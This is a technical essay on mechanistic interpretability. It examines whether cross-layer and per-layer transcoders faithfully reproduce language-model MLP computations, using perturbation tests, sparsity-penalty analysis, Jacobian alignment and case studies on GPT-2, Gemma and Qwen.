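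Even a harmless-looking collapse of several layers into one feature changes how the replacement model responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first MLP writes 1 unit along a Copenhagen direction and each of the next three MLPs adds half of the amount already there. The total grows from 1 to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375. A CLT can represent this with one layer-1 feature that writes 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125. If we remove the 1.5 units present after the second layer, the later MLPs in the original have nothing to amplify, and the final total is 0. The CLT's feature activated before the removal, so it still writes 0.75 and 1.125, and the final total is 1.875. The final total therefore changes by −3.375 in the original and by −1.5 in the CLT. The CLT's response has the right direction but less than half the right size, with a normalised error of 0.31.

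In this example the later layers only strengthen what is already there, so a reader of the CLT graph would still have the right general idea. The graph is more misleading when a later layer computes something new.

### A skipped step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network in which this happens. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each of the four inputs is 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, which test for the four ways that a pair can differ:

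$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad u_4 = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

The second layer has a single neuron, which combines them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 - 1).$$

For example, if $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, then $u_1$ and $u_3$ are 1, the other two are 0, and $z$ is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum inside the last bracket is 0 and so is $z$. Each of the nine values ($a$ to $d$, $u_1$ to $u_4$, and $z$) has its own direction in the residual stream.

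Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the correct intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detect pairs that do not differ and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. The CLT is in effect a lookup table, and its graph shows the inputs causing the answer in one step. A PLT trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but its second-layer features read only the intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

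They point out that breaking the link between the two layers breaks the original network, so the network does use the second step. They do not compare this with the CLT's response, but we can do so for the input above. If $u_1$ is set to 0 in the stream after the first layer, the original's second neuron receives $0 + 0 + 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, so $z$ falls from 1 to 0. In the CLT, $z$ stays at 1 because the feature that writes it reads only the inputs $a$ to $d$, which have not changed.

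This assumes that no second-layer feature turns on. The state with $a = 1$, $b = -1$ and $u_1 = 0$ never occurs in training, so those features were not trained to stay off there, and one might turn on. But an accidental activation would probably not produce the right answer.

On the second layer's output alone, the CLT has an error of 1, the same as a model that does not respond. Its score is better on the residual stream because both models carry the erased value forward. There, the original's response is −1 along the directions of both $u_1$ and $z$, while the CLT's is −1 along the direction of $u_1$ only. This gives a cosine of 0.71 and an error of 0.5, although the CLT has missed the entire second step.

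The choice of perturbation matters even more. Suppose an experimenter instead ablates the active CLT feature, and assume for simplicity that this feature alone writes $u_1 = 1$, $u_3 = 1$ and $z = 1$. In the CLT, all three values fall to 0. To make the same change in the original, the experimenter removes $u_1$ and $u_3$ from the first MLP's output and lets the second layer run. The second layer now receives no input, so $z$ falls to 0 in the original too. Because the two models agree exactly, the wrong graph passes the test.

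Reducing the feature's activation to one half would expose the mistake. The CLT's output falls to 0.5, but the original computes $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$. Completely ablating a feature can therefore seem to confirm a circuit with a missing step. Partial-strength perturbations, or perturbations along directions that no single feature writes, are more likely to reveal it.

### Why extra decoders cost little

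The CLT could have represented the second step with a second-layer feature. Lange and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty discourages it from doing so. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use is

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of its decoder vectors joined end to end. The length of a joined vector grows slowly. If a feature has $N$ decoder vectors of length 1, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, so writing to four layers only doubles it.

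The tanh function further reduces the penalty for the extra vectors because it levels off at 1. The table compares one feature that writes to several layers with separate features that each write to one layer. All features have activation 1. The table uses $c = 1$ for illustration and omits $\lambda$.

| Layers written to | Length of joined decoder | Cost of one feature | Cost of separate features |
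|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.00 | 6.85 |

Once a feature is active in an early layer, writing to eight more layers adds 0.24 to the sparsity penalty. Activating a new feature in just one of those layers would add 0.76.

Other ways of enforcing sparsity have the same bias. A TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of the most strongly activated features and has no sparsity penalty, so nothing discourages additional decoder vectors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLT with one limit on the number of active features across all layers. Each feature's score is its activation multiplied by the length of its joined decoder. Writing to more layers raises this score, which favors early features because they have more layers to write to.

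A shallow lookup table needs many more features as the problem grows. The toy network has only four inputs for which the answer is true, but with ten pairs instead of two there would be 1,024. The table would need a feature for each, while the original network would need only 20 first-layer neurons. Lange and colleagues accept that shortcuts may be infeasible in larger problems. The limit comes from the size of the dictionary rather than the sparsity penalty, which applies only to active features, because only one table entry is active at a time. A CLT with millions of features can't store every combination, but it may have room for the common ones. Olah's experiment also suggests that common inputs are the ones worth memorising.

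To remove the bias, Lange and colleagues propose adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector, so that writing to four layers counts four times as much as writing to one. They had not tested this. One developer who tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported informally that it made little difference to the spread of active features over layers. This may be because the tanh function flattens large values. With $c = 1$, four decoder vectors of length 1 would get a penalty of 0.999, hardly more than the 0.96 in the table. Applying tanh to each vector separately and then adding the results would raise the penalty to 3.05.

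Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers, such as the next five. This would also reduce the computation needed for training, but it would again split long amplification chains into pieces, and a feature could still skip a step within those layers. Penalising differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, as Olah proposed, removed the memorising feature in the absolute-value network.

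### Active features in GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

If CLTs in language models take shortcuts, their early layers should have more active features than later ones. Lange and colleagues tested this by training a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers at every layer. They were trained jointly, with the loss summed over layers as for the CLT, so the training set-up and the activations themselves are unlikely to explain the difference.

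They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, including memorised texts, sentences from the internet and prompts they wrote themselves. For each graph they calculated the share of the positive contribution to the top answer that came from features up to a given layer. This share rose steadily with depth in the PLT graphs, but in the CLT graphs nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers.

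Either a shortcut or legitimate compression would produce this concentration in early layers. When one CLT feature replaces a chain of Copenhagen features, it belongs to the first layer of the chain, and the graph attributes all of its later output to that layer. The concentration therefore shows that the CLT moves work to earlier layers, but not whether it skips steps. The Gemma comparison has a further weakness because the CLT and the PLTs came from different developers and differ in more than their decoders.

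Results are more mixed for the larger CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. The shared budget averages 10 active features per layer. Layer 3 received 13.8, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both results to early features being able to write to later layers, and cite Lange and colleagues for the layer 3 result. But layer 16, in the middle of the network, where reconstruction is hardest, received the most, at 14.4. A comparison CLT with the JumpReLU activation function peaked at the same layer. The extreme concentration in GPT-2's first layer is evidently not a general property of CLTs, even though early features do seem to take on some of the reconstruction of later layers.

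The static scores that Zhuo and colleagues report improved with this shift. Compared with a CLT that had to use 10 features in every layer, the CLT with the shared budget reconstructed the last nine layers worse and the other 27 better. Average reconstruction error fell from 27.6% to 27.1%, and the replacement score rose from 0.58 to 0.62. Both scores could also have improved if early features had taken over steps that the original model performs in its last layers, because neither depends on which layer a feature reads. They did not test responses to perturbations.

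Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for shortcuts by comparing features with individual neurons. In single-layer transcoders, they had found many features whose encoder and decoder vectors closely match those of one MLP neuron, a sign that the transcoder has copied a real part of the model. In two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that relied more on their cross-layer decoders matched neurons less well, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as a preliminary hint that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The result is weak evidence on its own, because a feature that correctly summarises many neurons in several layers would not closely match any single neuron either.

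### The MIT licence

Lange and colleagues also describe a case in which the two kinds of transcoder lead to different explanations. The MIT licence, a short legal text attached to a lot of software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" with nearly 100% probability. The question is whether the model only recalls the text or also uses general knowledge of grammar.

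In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the answer. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other activates on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. A few direct connections from words typical of the licence could be the memorised part. On this reading, the model uses its ordinary grammar, and memory adds a correction.

The CLT graph also has features that promote "sell", but Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features. The graph's features connect mainly to those in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. This would mean that the model has simply memorised the sentence.

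The verb features do seem to be general. They activated on 11 of 20 newly generated prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying them by −0.7 in the original model changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence, which the model cannot have memorised.

These experiments show that the verb features detect something in the original model's activations and that their decoder vectors affect its choice of verb form, but not that the original's own MLPs perform the same step. A late feature that promotes present-tense verbs changes the answer mostly through its direct effect on the logits, and it would do so even if the model normally produced "sell" by another route. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be right and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLTs.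 The CLT might also lack the feature only because its dictionary is too small, which would not indicate a bias towards shortcuts. In the abstract of the version of their paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Lange and colleagues still call the evidence from real models preliminary. Researchers also disagree about whether skipped steps matter if the predictions are right.

A response test could help decide between the two explanations, as it does in the XOR network. One of the PLTs' verb features is in layer 22. An experimenter could weaken the direction that this feature detects, just before layer 22, and measure how much less the MLP there promotes present-tense verbs. If the original's output falls and the CLT's stays the same, the CLT has skipped a step that the original performs. If the original's output hardly changes, that is evidence against the PLTs' explanation.

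## Very small perturbations and the comparison of Jacobians

To test the verb features, or any other part of a replacement model, researchers have to choose how large a perturbation to apply, and their choice can affect the result. They can avoid this choice by considering perturbations so small that the replacement model and the original network both respond in proportion to them. The comparison then depends only on the derivatives of the two models.

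### Agreement as the perturbation shrinks

With no perturbation, the error terms make the local replacement model agree exactly with the original. As the perturbation shrinks, both models' responses shrink to zero, and so does the gap between them. But cosine similarity and normalised error are relative measures, so neither has to improve as the perturbation shrinks.

Take one MLP and the transcoder that replaces it, and let $J_M$ and $J_R$ be their Jacobians, the matrices of first derivatives, at the clean input. If the input moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $v$, the MLP's output changes by about $\varepsilon J_M v$ and the transcoder's by about $\varepsilon J_R v$. The factor $\varepsilon$ cancels in both measures, which approach

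$$c \to \frac{(J_R v) \cdot (J_M v)}{\|J_R v\|\,\|J_M v\|}, \qquad E \to \frac{\|(J_R - J_M)\,v\|^2}{\|J_M v\|^2}.$$

The error term has no effect on either limit because the derivative of a constant is zero.

For example, suppose an MLP with one input and one output computes $x^2$, and its transcoder computes $3x - 2$. At $x = 1$ both give 1, so the reconstruction is perfect, but the MLP's slope there is 2 and the transcoder's is 3. The table also includes a first-order Taylor approximation of the MLP, which has the correct slope of 2.

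| Change in input | MLP's response | Transcoder's response | Transcoder's error | Taylor approximation's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.0201 | 0.0300 | 0.24 | 0.00002 |
| Limit | – | – | 0.25 | 0 |

As the perturbation shrinks, the transcoder's error rises to 0.25, while the Taylor approximation's error falls to zero. Ameisen and colleagues' analogy between the local replacement model and a Taylor approximation can therefore fail even for very small perturbations.

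The same reasoning applies across several layers, using Jacobians that combine the effects of every layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Even with perfect transcoders, the local replacement model would not be a Taylor approximation over several layers, because it freezes the normalisation denominators and so omits their derivatives.

A transcoder's Jacobian includes only the features that are active on the clean input, so a comparison of Jacobians is valid only for perturbations too small to move any feature across its threshold. In a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of features, some are probably very close to their thresholds, so these perturbations may have to be very small.

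### Jacobian alignment

The limits above concern one direction $v$. To get a single score for all directions, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, treated each Jacobian as one long list of numbers and took the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (J_R)_{ij}\,(J_M)_{ij}}{\|J_R\|_F\,\|J_M\|_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Shabalin and Piotrowski adopted the same measure and called it Jacobian alignment.

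If the entries of $v$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $(J_R v) \cdot (J_M v)$ equals the sum in the numerator, and the average of $\|J_M v\|^2$ equals $\|J_M\|_F^2$. Alignment is therefore a kind of average agreement over small random perturbations, weighted toward directions that produce strong responses.

This average can be high even when the MLP and the transcoder respond very differently along some directions. Suppose an MLP triples its input along one direction and leaves it unchanged along another, while the transcoder triples the first and reverses the second. The alignment is $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$, even though the responses along the second direction are opposite. Because alignment is a cosine, it also ignores overall size.

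A low alignment can mislead too, because a transcoder could match the original network's response poorly for random perturbations and still match it well for realistic ones. Replacing the random vectors with differences between real activations would bring the test closer to the upstream-feature perturbations that Ameisen and colleagues prefer.

### Alignment on Gemma 3 4B

A Jacobian also splits neatly into contributions from individual units:

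$$J_M = \sum_{i} w_i\,(\nabla a_i)^{\top}, \qquad J_R = \sum_{f \text{ active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ writes, and $\nabla a_i$ is the derivative of its activation with respect to the MLP's input. The vectors $d_f$ and $e_f$ are the decoder and encoder vectors of transcoder feature $f$. If a feature reads and writes the same directions as a neuron, its term in the second sum resembles that neuron's term in the first.

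Shabalin and Piotrowski used this to find which features account for the alignment. They define a neuron feature as one whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of the same neuron, which here meant cosine similarities above 0.7. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment between the transcoder and the MLP was about 0.3. Neuron features alone scored nearly the same, while all other features together scored about 0.05. The late layers of six transcoders for three sizes of Gemma 3 showed the same pattern, though the other features typically scored about 0.1.

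These other features made up about 91% of the dictionary and 36% of all activations at layer 22, in the sparser of two transcoders that Google released for this model. These figures use a slightly looser definition, with a cutoff of 0.6. The features are even more common early in the network. In the first third of the layers, at most 33% of the nodes in attribution graphs were neuron features, so this kind of evidence gives little support to most early nodes in these graphs.

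Alignment varied between transcoders for this layer. The table covers two that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained and two from Google. Reconstruction errors are comparable only within each pair, because Google's transcoders predict the MLP output after an additional normalisation step.

| Transcoder | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, sparser | 32 | 19.5% | 0.23 |
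| Shabalin and Piotrowski, denser | 64 | 16.6% | 0.28 |
| Google, sparser | 47 | 15.6% | 0.20 |
| Google, denser | 154 | 10.6% | 0.30 |

That normalisation step also affects the alignment. At many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features align with its weights and would dominate the score, so Shabalin and Piotrowski divide Google's decoder vectors by those weights before comparing. Because a few units can dominate the score, it needs this sort of check on every new model.

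The remaining features may still be useful for predicting larger changes even if the alignment is low. In the $x^2$ example, the transcoder had the wrong slope but predicted the response to a change of 1 perfectly. Similarly, a feature for a two-word phrase might correctly predict what changes when the phrase is replaced by another, even if its response to a tiny shift is wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they measured faithfulness only through Jacobians, not with interventions.

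In one of their case studies, on addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the contributions of neuron features that match known arithmetic neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features writing to the same directions had strong effects. This is good evidence that those neuron features matter to the answer. But the case study does not compare the transcoder's response with the MLP's, so it does not show how well the two would agree under the same ablation.

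### Predictions, reconstruction and Jacobians

Shabalin and Piotrowski's sparsified neurons gave better next-token predictions than transcoders despite worse reconstruction. The Jacobian results are consistent with this, since many features that help to reconstruct the output contribute almost nothing to alignment.

However, some of the neurons' advantage in KL divergence could come from the training objective. The neurons needed a linear correction, which was trained to minimise both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the replacement's predictions and the original's. Transcoders trained layer by layer are not normally trained to minimise this KL divergence.

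Without the correction, the sparsified neurons matched or exceeded the transcoder's Jacobian alignment across late layers. But on the same model, their KL divergence was high and their reconstruction error was above 100%, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The extra normalisation step in Gemma 3 probably causes much of the reconstruction error. Even so, a replacement layer can evidently have better Jacobian alignment than a transcoder and still be a poor substitute for the MLP.

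The preliminary result on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is more indirect because it compares the directions of features and neurons rather than Jacobians. In the two open CLTs, features unlike any neuron generally had more than 80% of their squared decoder length in later layers. A distinct group of neuron-like features in late layers had about 50% there. Either unfaithful connections or legitimate merging of several layers could produce this pattern.

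### How high alignment could be

A sparse transcoder usually cannot reach a perfect alignment of 1, so 1 is the wrong standard for judging an alignment of 0.3. Each active feature responds to changes along only one direction, its encoder vector. A transcoder with 47 active features therefore does not respond to any small change at right angles to all 47 encoder vectors, which means its Jacobian has rank at most 47.

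The best possible alignment for a Jacobian of rank $k$ depends on the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the MLP's Jacobian, which measure how strongly it responds along its main directions:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}.$$

The residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions. If the MLP responded equally strongly along all of them, the ceiling for 47 features would be $\sqrt{47/2560}$, or 0.14. The measured scores are higher, so the MLP must respond much more strongly along some directions than others. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the actual ceilings and concluded that sparsified neurons achieve most of the possible score. In late layers, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the neurons. The scores could therefore improve, but by much less than the difference between 0.3 and 1.

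Olah gives a reason why even the ceiling may be the wrong target. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features, which is called superposition. If one active feature is spread over ten neurons, he expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for the other features those neurons help represent. The small values are side effects of superposition, and a good explanation of the computation should leave them out.

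These side effects could lower alignment considerably. Suppose the large singular value is 1 and the nine small ones are each 0.5. A transcoder that captured the real feature perfectly and nothing else would have an alignment of $1/\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.25}$, or 0.55. If the small values were each 0.3, its alignment would be 0.74. Nobody knows how much of a real MLP's Jacobian comes from such side effects, so we can't say how far below the maximum an ideal transcoder would score.

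Superposition could also bias the comparison toward neuron features. A feature that copies a neuron also copies its side effects, which are part of the MLP's Jacobian. A feature that isolates one meaning shared by several neurons would match the Jacobian less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a possible case on a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red". No single neuron at layer 22 responded only to redness, but two transcoder features did, and their decoder vectors were close to weighted combinations of four neurons.

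### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

If low rank is what holds transcoders back, units that respond along many directions at once should match Jacobians better. Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement for MLPs out of such units. Where an active transcoder feature always writes along one fixed direction, each of theirs applies a linear transform to the whole input:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x.$$

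The factor $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$ determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly, and the matrix product $U_t V_t$ determines what the transform does to the input. The best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a mixture of ranks between 32 and 512, with more low-rank transforms than high-rank ones.

Their motivation came partly from arithmetic. They had found that transcoders break addition into a lookup table, with separate features for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". Other work suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically so that simple transformations can add them. A single transform might capture a rule that a transcoder would need many features to represent.

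On the 18-layer model from the circuit tracing paper, the mixtures had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders with the same number of active units. The transcoders' alignment also appeared to get worse as they grew, while the mixtures' alignment was more stable. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the higher alignment to the rank of a mixture's Jacobian, which can be much higher than the number of active transforms.

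The decline with transcoder size is the more worrying result for circuit tracing. Researchers usually train larger transcoders to lower reconstruction error, and the decline suggests that doing so may also make the derivatives less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues similarly found that larger dictionaries reproduced the length of responses less accurately, although they tested cross-layer transcoders with finite perturbations.

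However, the comparison at equal numbers of active units gives the mixtures an advantage, because a transform of rank 512 can respond along 512 directions but counts as one unit, just like a feature that responds along one. A comparison at equal total rank would show whether the mixtures find the right directions more reliably or just have more of them. Lindsey and colleagues also found it harder to work out what each transform does to its input than when it activates, which they found about as interpretable as transcoder features. They had not repeated the Jacobian comparison on Haiku, and they describe the whole project as preliminary.

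### From one MLP to the residual stream

An alignment of 0.3 seems hard to reconcile with the cosine of about 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues measured one layer after a perturbation. Much of the difference could come from the residual stream, which carries a perturbation forward unchanged in both models.

Suppose the perturbation has length 1, the MLP and its transcoder each respond with a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it, and the cosine between these two vectors is 0.3. Each model's total response, the perturbation plus this vector, then has a squared length of $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$, and the dot product of the two totals is $1 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 1.075$. The cosine between the totals is $1.075/1.25 = 0.86$.

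More generally, if the MLP responses have length $s$ and a mutual cosine of $c$, the total cosine is $(1 + s^2 c)/(1 + s^2)$:

| Length of MLP responses, $s$ | Total cosine at $c = 0$ | Total cosine at $c = 0.3$ | Total cosine at $c = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

In the first entry, the MLP responses are half as long as the perturbation and completely unrelated to each other, yet the total cosine is 0.80 and the normalised error is 0.4, the two main figures that Ameisen and colleagues report. Their transcoders didn't necessarily respond at random, because the real lengths are unknown. If the MLP responses were twice as long as the perturbation, a total cosine of 0.8 would require a mutual cosine of 0.75. Without the real lengths, we can infer little from the two figures about how well the transcoders respond.

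The calculation also assumes that the published figures describe the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues write only that they subtract clean "activations" from perturbed ones. They add two of their three perturbations to the residual stream and scale some perturbations relative to the magnitude of layer 6, which suggests that they compared residual streams but doesn't prove it. If they compared MLP outputs alone, 0.8 would be a much more impressive result, and the residual stream could not explain the contrast with 0.3.

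The two measurements differ in other ways too. Jacobian alignment averages over all directions at a single MLP, while the figure of 0.8 comes from finite perturbations that resemble the model's normal activity. The first was measured with per-layer transcoders for Gemma, and the second with a CLT for an 18-layer research model. Measuring both on the same model, and reporting the MLP outputs separately from the residual stream, would show how much each difference contributes.

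### Training transcoders to match Jacobians

Since ordinary training has no term for how outputs change, an obvious remedy is to add one. Olah proposes a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$L_{\text{Jacobian}} = \|J_M - J_R\|_F^2.$$

Unlike Jacobian alignment, this loss also penalises derivatives of the wrong size. Calculating it directly would take a great deal of computation, because each Jacobian for Gemma 3 4B has about 6.6 million entries and training would need a new pair for every token at every layer.

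Olah's solution is to compare the Jacobians along a random vector. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_M v - J_R v\|^2 = \|J_M - J_R\|_F^2.$$

A small example shows why this works. Suppose the difference between the Jacobians is a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), whose squared entries add up to 14. Multiplying it by $v = (1, 1)$ gives (3, 3), with a squared length of 18. Multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(-1, -3)$, with a squared length of 10. The average is 14, and the other two choices of signs give the same values. Any single estimate is off by 4, but training averages over many tokens. Calculating a product such as $J_M v$ also takes much less computation than calculating the full matrix.

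Machine learning researchers already use this idea elsewhere and call it Sobolev training. *DeepLight* (2026) applied it to an image-to-image network that predicts how light travels through tissue. Sampling just one direction of the Jacobian for each training image improved both the accuracy of the derivatives and the network's performance on new inputs. The method can therefore work with high-dimensional inputs and outputs, though that network's units did not need to be sparse and readable.

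This loss removed the memorising feature in Olah's absolute-value network because that feature gives the wrong Jacobian at the repeated input. For the first three inputs and outputs, the true Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but the memorising feature (with its encoder scale set to 1) makes all nine entries one. The six wrong entries add 6 to the Jacobian loss each time the input appears, while memorising avoids the sparsity penalty on two features. By this count, memorising increases the total loss once the weight on the Jacobian loss exceeds a third of the penalty for one active feature. The features for those three inputs still remained slightly rotated away from the correct directions.

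Real transcoders could satisfy the loss without becoming more faithful. Olah points out that a feature can have large weights, and therefore a large effect on the Jacobian, while a strongly negative bias keeps it barely active. Suppose matching the Jacobian requires a slope of 1 along some direction. A feature with encoder and decoder vectors of length 1 provides that slope whether its activation is 2 or 0.01. At 0.01, however, the feature adds almost nothing to the output, and a slight change in the input can switch it off.

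A sparsity penalty proportional to activation is 200 times smaller for the barely active feature than for the other one. The tanh penalty is closer to counting active features, so it reduces this ratio to 10 (0.10 against 1.00) when its scale $c$ is 10. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector. Whichever penalty they choose, researchers should use finite perturbations to evaluate a transcoder trained this way, since a good Jacobian score could merely reflect this kind of manipulation.

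It is also hard to adjust the thresholds using the Jacobian loss. A threshold affects the Jacobian only by determining which features are active, so moving it slightly usually leaves the Jacobian unchanged. The gradient of the loss with respect to the threshold is therefore usually zero, and training would have to rely on approximate gradients, as it already does for the thresholds of JumpReLU features.

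According to the superposition argument, a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce the side effects of superposition as well as the real features, and would need many more active features to do so. Olah therefore recommends improving the match without expecting it to be exact.

For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a penalty on each later layer's Jacobian would discourage the skipped step in the XOR network, but it would also discourage merging a chain of Copenhagen features into one. Strict matching at every layer would therefore remove much of the reason for using a CLT. Nobody seems to have studied this problem.

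### Related training methods on language models

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no language-model transcoder trained with a Jacobian-matching loss. The closest results come from methods that change training in other ways.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tried three ways of tying transcoder features to neurons at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, all with 32 active features. The simplest starts training with encoder vectors that point along neuron directions. It raised Jacobian alignment from 0.225 to 0.238 and lowered KL divergence, but reconstruction error rose from 19.5% to 20.9%. Adding a loss that pulls each feature towards a combination of a few neurons raised alignment to 0.232, and allowing a feature to activate only when its assigned neuron is among the most active raised it to 0.230. Doubling the number of active features had a much larger effect, raising alignment to 0.276.

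Another approach, used in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), is to train per-layer and cross-layer transcoders to minimise the KL divergence between the replacement's next-token probabilities and the original's. Each transcoder receives either the original model's activations or, in another version, activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The paper evaluates each transcoder under both conditions and with only one MLP replaced at a time, because a perfectly faithful replacement would give similar results in all three cases.

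Unlike ordinary training, training on inputs that contain earlier errors exposes transcoders to disturbances. But it rewards them for producing the right final prediction, which they can do by cancelling those errors. The original MLP might pass the same disturbance on or amplify it. A replacement model trained this way could therefore predict tokens better but respond less like the original to perturbations.

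*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives a related example in which close agreement between internal states did not guarantee that one model's layers would work properly alongside another's. It trained sparse adapters to account for the differences between a base model and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained for reasoning. When the training omitted a term called the bridging loss, the adapted model's internal states still had a low normalised error. But when adapter layers replaced only some of the reasoning model's layers, KL divergence was substantially higher than with the bridging loss.

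## Whether matching responses show matching mechanisms

Suppose a replacement model did well on all these tests and its responses closely matched the original's at every layer. A researcher who concluded that the two models work by the same steps would be reasoning like this:

1. If two models share a mechanism, they respond alike to corresponding perturbations.
2. The replacement model and the original responded alike to the perturbations tried.
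3. Therefore they share a mechanism.

Matching responses are evidence of a shared mechanism but not proof, because models with different mechanisms could also respond alike. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a model with a different mechanism would pass the same test. Suppose a researcher initially thinks that a shared mechanism is 50% likely, and that a model with the right mechanism would pass 90% of the time. If a model with the wrong mechanism would pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the probability of a shared mechanism to 75%. If the wrong one would pass 85% of the time, the probability rises only to 51%. Fully ablating the CLT's feature in the XOR network was a weak test in this sense, since the wrong graph passed it.

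### Two ways to multiply

After Lange and colleagues published online their results on skipped steps, one of them used multiplication to explain how two circuits can give the same answers on every input but compute them differently. A network could multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in schools.

To compute 23 × 14, repeated addition starts at 0 and adds 23 14 times. Long multiplication works out 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230, then adds the results. Both methods give 322, and since both are correct for all positive whole numbers, we can't distinguish them by their answers, whichever of these numbers we choose as inputs.

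Changing a number during the calculation can distinguish the two procedures. Both procedures reach 92 partway through, which takes four additions in repeated addition, so an experimenter can pause them there, change one number and let them finish. In the table, a step is one addition in the first procedure and one partial product in the second.

| Change made at the pause | Repeated addition | Long multiplication |
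|---|---|---|
| None | 322 | 322 |
| 92 becomes 93 | 323 | 323 |
| 23 becomes 24 for all remaining steps | 332 | 332 |
| 23 becomes 24 for the next step only | 323 | 332 |
| 14 becomes 15 | 345 | 322 |

Changing the 92 does not distinguish the two procedures, because both carry the difference through to the answer, much as the residual stream carries a disturbance forward in both models. The last two changes do distinguish them, because their effects depend on when each procedure uses the changed number. After the pause, repeated addition uses 23 ten more times, while long multiplication uses it once. Repeated addition also still needs the 14 to determine when to stop, whereas long multiplication no longer uses the digit 4.

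An experimenter who changed only the running total would find perfect agreement, no matter how many values they tried. Agreement across a few different kinds of perturbation is therefore better evidence of matching mechanisms than agreement across many perturbations of the same kind.

### How much room layer-by-layer matching leaves

Olah's comparison with sorting programs partly answers this worry. Long multiplication could not be mistaken for repeated addition if it had to produce the totals 23, 46, 69 and so on after each step. Transcoders face a similar requirement at every layer, so an accurate set of PLTs is unlikely to use a completely different algorithm. But Olah claims only that this requirement limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, and his absolute-value network shows that a transcoder can still get the mechanism wrong within one layer.

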